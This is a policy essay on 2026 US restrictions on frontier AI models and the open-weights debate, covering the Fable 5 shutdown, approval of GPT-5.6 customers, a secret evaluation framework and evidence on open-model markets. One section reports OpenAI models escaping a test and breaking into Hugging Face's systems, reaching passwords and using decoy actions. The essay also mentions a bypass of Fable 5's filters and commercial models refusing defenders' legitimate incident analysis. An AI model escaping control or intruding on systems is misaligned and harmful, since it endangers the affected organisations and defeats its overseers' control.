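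Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their dependence on decisions in Washington. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, did not think the order was a deliberate weapon against Europe. For someone who values non-domination, the intention matters less than the power, because a hospital in Lyon depends on officials whom French voters cannot remove, even if those officials are friendly.

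Hardly anyone has measured these losses. The evidence consists of statements in lawsuits, officials' remarks and investors' predictions, nearly all from people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how many customers were using Fable 5 on 12 June, how many switched to Opus 4.8 and how many left. A firm that recorded how long its staff took to do the same tasks with each model could also estimate what it lost.

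### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was milder, since nobody lost a model they already had. It delayed general release by 13 days. OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but Axios reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer.

The government had some reason to worry about the strongest version, Sol. OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks and used about a third as much output. Sol also found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged Sol better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks from start to finish.

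The limits also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A startup that spent $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 could have saved $5,000 a month by switching, so the 13-day wait cost it about $2,200. That is a small loss, but it is hard to see what the wait achieved if Terra could do little that GPT-5.5 could not. However, OpenAI reported that all three versions had improved at hacking, so even the cheaper ones may have posed some extra danger.

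OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a general release, but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its objection is partly commercial, because it earns nothing from customers it cannot serve. OpenAI also has a fair point that temporary measures can last. Officials who approve 20 customers for one model will find it easier to do so for the next, and a company that wants a quick release has a strong reason to agree each time.

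Experts at the Commerce Department used the delay to test the models, and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer their questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. But testing does not require a list of approved customers. The government could have asked OpenAI to withhold the models from everyone else until the tests were finished. Fewer people would then have had GPT-5.6 in those two weeks, but officials would not have given chosen companies a head start on their competitors.

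### Acting before anyone is hurt

A government that waits for a cyberattack before restricting a model acts too late. If the model is closed, officials can restore access after two weeks, but a patient who dies while a hospital's computers are down cannot be brought back. Officials may also know about dangers they cannot describe publicly. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the Anthropic model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If those systems had serious unrepaired flaws, announcing the details would have helped attackers.

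A developer also should not be the only judge of its own product. Anthropic had just filed to go public and stood to lose a lot by withdrawing its best model. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own planes. Anthropic agreed with the principle, writing even in its protest on the night of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

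Whether this ban was worth it depends on how much danger it removed. Suppose, using invented figures, that closing both models cost customers $50 million and that a serious attack would do $2 billion of damage. The ban would then have had to reduce the chance of such an attack by at least 2.5 percentage points. If an attack on government systems would do $100 billion of damage, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough. Both sides could therefore be reasonable. Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass in Amazon's report added almost no danger, in which case even a short ban did more harm than good. An official who saw the bypass as a sign of wider weakness could think that losing Fable 5 for a few weeks was worth it to reduce the risk of an attack.

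The second view is harder to defend because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, so people could still get help with finding flaws. A temporary ban made sense if the danger was the much greater skill blocked by Fable 5's filters, but Lutnick never said it was. The comparison with drugs and aircraft is also limited, because drug companies know in advance which trials they must run and can read the regulator's reasons if it turns them down.

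### Who gets on the list

The government's role in choosing customers extended beyond GPT-5.6. According to a CNBC report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, began to need government approval in July. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

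Constantin linked the approvals to Gold Eagle, a body the White House announced on 14 July that brings government and companies together to find and repair software flaws. Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Complaint* (2026), objected that the White House had not disclosed which companies were taking part or what terms they had agreed to.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership of the list one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. Rothrock said that around 100 organisations reportedly had early access, but that Legion did not know whether its competitors were among them and had no way to apply. In April a firm that wanted Mythos could lobby Anthropic, but by the autumn it might have had to lobby the government too, and a three-person firm is unlikely to know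 which officials to contact.

Trump's order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. This could do more for those hospitals than a general release, since many could not use a powerful model without help. The order does not mention the small companies that hospitals hire to test their networks.

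### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for reviewing new models by 1 August, but the White House decided not to publish it. An unnamed official agreed it was unclassified but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the talks, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

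The public knows the framework's contents only from unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings, whose accounts Axios reported and Protect Democracy summarised. The framework covers only closed models with advanced abilities that could endanger national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a secure place, record who used it and restrict its own employees' access. That limit on employees is unusual. Most restrictions on AI leave the developer free to use its own model, which is why Howard warned that they concentrate power.

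Under the executive order, the government's chosen partners get the model after the 30 days, with no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else. For a small firm waiting to buy the model, this open-ended delay is a bigger problem than the 30 days.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security, but argued that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and could entrench the largest companies.

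They gave no example of a laboratory that had been harmed. If the reports are right, developers of open models have even gained an advantage, because they avoid a 30-day review that their closed competitors must undergo. The argument is stronger for a small developer of closed models, which cannot tell whether its next model will need a review and so doesn't know whether to budget for a month without sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have read the rules and can plan around them.

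Publishing the framework would not have revealed which abilities trigger a review, because Trump's order puts those tests in a separate, classified document. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House has defended keeping some aspects of the evaluation secret. Test questions should be secret because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding how long a review lasts or how a company can become a trusted partner.

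Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and asked the court to make officials hand over what they could by the end of September. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and does not appear to have published it since. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request.

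The administration's approach shifted again on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Trump called this self-policing. The free-market Cato Institute liked the accord's flexibility but complained in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it does not explain when, how or on what grounds the government may still intervene. A company that signed the accord could therefore still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

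### Why procedure matters apart from access

Suppose 1,000 security firms want early access to a model and the government admits 100. It could publish its criteria, give reasons to the 900 it turns down and let them appeal, or its officials could choose in private and explain nothing. The same number of firms, perhaps even the same firms, would get the model either way, so someone who only counts options would see no difference.

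Publishing the criteria would make a large difference to the 900. A firm that failed because of poor record-keeping could improve it and apply again, and one that failed because an official had confused it with another company could have the mistake corrected. Competitors and journalists could also check whether the successful firms met the criteria or just had friends in the administration. The government would not have to admit any more firms, so people who favour strict limits on AI can support publication as readily as those who want no limits.

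An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, made a similar argument about the June ban: even if the government was right about the bypass, it needed a standard way to test the claim and choose a proportionate response, instead of taking one technology company's word over another's. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute worried that the government could now shut down a laboratory whenever anyone reported a flaw. Amazon had no obvious reason to harm a company it had invested in, but the next report might come from a direct competitor.

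Unclear rules also put off investors. Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that test and certify AI systems, said in a sworn statement that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule, but not on one they cannot read. Tom Chavez of super{set}, which founds and funds startups and was then about to finance two young AI companies, said secrecy favours established companies because new ones have no government-relations staff. Neither investor named a startup that had failed because of the secrecy, and both would benefit from seeing the framework. Still, their argument fits Hayek's preference for general rules known in advance.

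Calling the process voluntary makes it harder to challenge. A company that receives a formal refusal can take it to court, as Bernstein did over his encryption software, but a firm left off a partner list has no formal refusal to contest, because the developer chose the partners after talking to officials. By its own terms, the executive order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A voluntary process can be faster and more flexible than a licence, and a developer with enough money may be able to say no, but its customers don't get that choice.

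Fair procedure can conflict with speed. If officials learn that people are using a model to help them attack power stations, they cannot spend a month collecting comments, but they could act first and explain soon afterwards. For instance, an emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless officials showed their evidence to an independent reviewer with the necessary security clearance. Lutnick's ban lasted 18 days, so he would have had to justify it once under that rule. Anthropic asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and its customers would have an even better claim to one if they could take part.

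## The dispute over open weights in July 2026

On 24 July 2026, six weeks after a government order took Fable 5 offline, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter defending open-weight models. They were responding to reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Earlier that month, the Beijing company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which matched the best American models in several areas and was free for anyone to download.

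### The letter and its signatories

The signatories' first claim in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced open model without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. This is plausible for routine work, since a firm sorting invoices rarely needs the best model on the market.

They also argued that open weights increase competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, hosting and applications. Customers also gain control, because they can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. The June suspension made this argument more persuasive, since Anthropic's customers had just lost a model overnight.

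But customers can keep only the version they have downloaded, and they depend on the developer to publish the next one. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness to developers were less than half the short-term costs. Developers must therefore be publishing weights mostly for longer-term reasons, which can change. Meta once championed open models but has stepped back, according to Dawn.

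On security, the signatories conceded that nobody can take back published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that, as with open-source software, more people will find a model's weaknesses if more people can examine it.

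The comparison with software is only partly right. Developers repair a flaw in an operating system once someone finds it, and most users install the repair. If someone finds that an open-weight model will help design a virus, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

The signatories also defended distillation as a common way to improve models, which surprised Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They wanted specific laws against unlawful copying of closed models rather than broad limits on the technique. This matters to small developers because distillation can give them a cheap model for a narrow job.

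The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. By 27 July there were 77, according to PPC Land (2026). The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270 by 3 August and included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not sign.

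A company's source of income helps to predict its side in this dispute, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out. Nvidia sells the chips that many open models run on, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, are trying to depend on it less. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, wants lower prices, as its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Anthropic sells only closed models and was preparing to go public, so cheap open competitors threatened its profits.

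OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising *New York Times* reporting, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI told the newspaper that progress in Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Forlini suggests that the company may also have wanted to discourage officials from deciding which models it could sell, as they had just done with GPT-5.6. Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake, so we can't judge who was right by their motives.

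### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because developers cannot easily add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the weights. But he pointed out that banning American businesses from using the models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate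 American businesses.

He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed proposals to exempt the less capable models that startups and academics produce. He thought tests, rather than assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

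Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its claims about access and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written that many researchers can examine open models and develop safeguards, but more people working on safeguards does not mean the safeguards will hold. His objection about defence is also a good one. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination programme takes years even if it goes well. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw in a day. Wide access could therefore help defenders in computer security and still help attackers in biology.

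Testing open and closed models in the same way could still affect them differently. If a closed model fails a hacking test, the developer can add a filter and then sell it. The developer of an open model can add the same filter, but users can remove it, so careful testers would have to judge the model without it. Mandatory testing could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open models, even though Amodei does not want a ban. That might be justified, but his post does not explain what would happen to an open model that fails, which a startup relying on such models would want to know.

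In August, David Sacks attacked the idea of an AI regulator, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would be held up awaiting approval while China ignored the rules (Fortune, 2026). Amodei had already conceded that testing would have to be global to work. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. Without such cooperation, American open models would be delayed for testing while people downloaded untested Chinese ones.

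### What officials considered, and what they did

American officials had tried to restrict Chinese models before. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. Officials also discussed a government warning against the models, restrictions under supply-chain laws, and an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. For small hosting companies, the last option could have amounted to a ban, because they could hardly guarantee the security of a model they had not trained.

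Officials who worried about innovation blocked these efforts. An interagency committee did approve adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Kimi K3 revived the idea. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling Fable. Moonshot said the model's gains came from changes to its design. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration was defending open weights in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder reports that they backed off for the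 time being after the outcry in Silicon Valley and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

The unpublished framework that officials finished in August expressly exempts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

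Instead, the government restricted computing power. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects to take at least 12 months between major models, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing. Some operators that already supply Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

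This fits the argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls work only at certain points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. For an American startup, the rule is much milder than a ban. The startup can keep using every Chinese model it already has, and nobody needs to inspect its computers, though it may have to wait longer for the next Chinese model.

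China may also restrict the supply. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on the weights of its most advanced models, with consultation open until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the criteria, which include 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ training calculations or a place in the world's top ten. The ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure but promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Exporters of the listed technologies must register first, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. Firms that chose Chinese weights to avoid depending on Washington could therefore depend on Beijing for their next upgrade.

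### Whether open models help small developers innovate

The most careful evidence on prices comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models, from May to September 2025. For each model, they recorded how many tokens customers used, what customers paid for them, and how the model scored on independent tests.

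Open models cost on average about 84 per cent less per token than closed ones and scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of advanced science questions. Competition among providers explains much of the difference in price. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The average time open models took to match the best closed model on the science test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

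Yet customers used closed models for about 80 per cent of their tokens. Nagle and Yue identified cases where an open model was both cheaper and better on the tests, and calculated that switching to it could have saved customers across the market about $24.8 billion in 2025. They estimated that existing users of open models would have lost only between $350 million and $1.23 billion by switching to closed ones, so open models were worth far less to customers that year than they could have been.

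The $24.8 billion figure is probably too high, because customers may have had good reasons for their choice that the tests did not measure, such as reliability or technical support. Also, OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market. Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, but the finding that most customers preferred closed models does little to help the foundation's case.

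Customers' habits changed quickly in 2026. The figures in the table come from Nagle and Yue, Dawn, the investor Tunguz, CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) and Fortune (2026). They all describe OpenRouter but measure different things.

| Period | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | Open models' average share (Nagle and Yue) | 21% of tokens, 4% of revenue |
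| April 2025–April 2026 | Chinese developers' share of the nine largest suppliers' tokens (CodeSOTA) | Rose from 15% to 52% |
| January–June 2026 | Combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Dawn) | Fell from 55% to 33% |
| 2 June 2026 | Open-weight models' share of tokens (Tunguz) | 69% |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's share (Fortune) | 12% of tokens, about half of spending |

Lower prices and a series of strong Chinese releases are more likely causes of the fall from 55 to 33 per cent than the June restrictions. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, near the end of the period, and open models already had most of the tokens ten days earlier. The restrictions may have encouraged some customers to switch afterwards, and founders told Dawn that the shutdown made them take open models more seriously.

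American models' share fell while total use was growing, so customers did not necessarily abandon them. CodeSOTA found that the total number of tokens grew about elevenfold in the year to April. If Chinese developers' share rose from 15 to 52 per cent in that time, everyone else's tokens still grew about sixfold. Token counts also understate how much customers spend on expensive models. Anthropic had 12 per cent of tokens but about half the spending, which suggests that customers use cheap open models for large volumes of simple work and pay more for difficult tasks.

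None of these figures measures how many new products open models made possible. Suppose one firm moves its customer service chatbot to an open model to save money. Its customers may get a lower price, but the product is much the same. Another firm builds a tool that reads medical scans on a hospital's own computers, because the hospital won't let patients' images leave the building. That product could not exist without downloadable weights. OpenRouter's figures include the chatbot but not the medical tool, so the data is worst at measuring the kind of innovation that the letter's signatories cared about most.

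Evidence that open weights led to new products is mostly examples, such as AI Dungeon and the tools that volunteers built around Stable Diffusion. The evidence on research is a little better. Upadhyay and colleagues count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's Llama to develop safety methods, and several of those methods later worked on closed models. Interviews with a few founders who were annoyed about losing Fable 5 cannot show how much startups depend on open weights. A good survey would ask a random sample of startups which products they could not have launched without open weights, and what they would have used instead.

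Some of the open models may be cheap copies of closed ones. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are largely free-riding on research that closed developers paid for. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. Such copying lowers prices now but could give developers less reason to fund the next advance. Even so, Anthropic has so far earned a large share of customers' spending.

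### How Hugging Face defended itself

In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to work out what the models had done in more than 17,000 recorded actions, including which passwords they had reached and which actions were decoys.

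They first sent the records to leading commercial models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, later reported were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The records were full of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them finish in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any stolen passwords or attack data to another company.

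Supporters of open models thought this proved their point. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

Supporters of closed models can point out that OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and stopped its researchers from using it. OpenAI could not have done this if it had published the weights. But the attack came from inside a closed developer, so keeping weights private had not prevented it.

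The case supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a defender sometimes needs a capable model immediately, without filters and under its own control. Even with a vetted account at Anthropic, Hugging Face's staff would have had to send stolen passwords to an outside company. Hugging Face wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

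Hugging Face's successful defence supports Amodei's argument against a ban, though one case doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. If American companies had been forbidden to use Chinese models that July, Hugging Face would have lost its best available tool and the attack would have gone ahead anyway. Small firms may find it harder to follow Hugging Face's example, since the company had suitable computers and expert staff. But a security firm that serves several hospitals could run one open model for all of them.

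### Marginal risk in 2024 and now

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge such disputes in 2024. To show that open models make a particular harm worse, they argued, a researcher should take six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how great the risk already is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
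5. Judge how easily defences could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Criminals already write fraudulent emails, for example, and email services already filter them. To establish that an open model adds risk, a researcher would therefore have to show not only that it can write a convincing email, but that its emails get past the filters more often or deceive more people, and that email services could not easily respond.

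The US Commerce Department took a similar approach that July, after President Biden asked for advice on open weights. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but did not rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and to be ready to act if they grew.

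That was sensible advice for the models of 2024, but open models have since become much stronger. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which can find real flaws in software. A study from 2024 therefore cannot show that today's open models add little risk. A high score on a hacking test does not show that a new model adds a lot of risk either, because attackers may already have an equally good open model.

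Most of the added risk probably comes from the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Attackers cannot easily use a closed model of the same ability instead, because its supplier can filter requests and close accounts. A second open model at that level adds much less risk. Officials who want to monitor open weights should therefore examine the leading open model most closely, preferably before its release.

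The August framework provides for reviews of closed models only. Once an open model is released, officials can download and test it without anyone's permission, but by then they can't stop the release. They can still warn hospitals and software companies about what the model can do. Such a warning could be very useful against hacking, but it might come too late for a biological weapon.

### Middle courses

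A developer can try to make an open model less dangerous before publishing it, for instance by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This would probably reduce the danger but not remove it, because a model that handles ordinary code well could still infer a good deal about how to break it.

Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing a filter, because someone has to find the material and train the model on it. But a skilled attacker could do that. A model trained on less material about attacks could also be worse at helping defenders analyse records like Hugging Face's. The method might work better in biology, where less of the dangerous knowledge follows from skills that ordinary users need. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer.

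Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes putting the controls in computer chips instead. He argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards suppliers that nobody monitors. Under his proposal, people could download weights freely, but chips would help verify how the weights were used. This might catch someone using thousands of chips, but older chips would lack the controls. The proposal also raises Howard's worry again that limits on AI require surveillance of people's computers, and Gomes accepts that civil liberties would need protection.

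Upadhyay and colleagues propose a different kind of compromise, in which large developers would publish miniature "analog models". A developer would train each one on the same data as its large model and distil that model's abilities into it. Anyone could use and alter it under a permissive licence. The estimated cost is about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model.

That estimate of about $93,000 is for a miniature with 8 billion parameters. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the rule would allow miniatures with 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the largest would cost about $1.2 million, which a leading developer could still easily afford.

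Small developers would get a regular supply of free models that no supplier could withdraw. But Upadhyay and colleagues intend the miniatures to be too weak to compete with the large models, so they would help researchers more than firms that need the best performance. Researchers studying the miniatures would also miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only in large models.

The proposal depends on miniatures being similar enough to large models for safety methods to transfer from one to the other. But methods of attack might transfer too, so criminals could practise on the miniature until they found a way around the large model's safeguards. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before publication, and the permitted delay of up to three months would give developers time to strengthen those safeguards. Even so, the more closely a miniature resembled the large model, the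 more useful it would be to both researchers and criminals.
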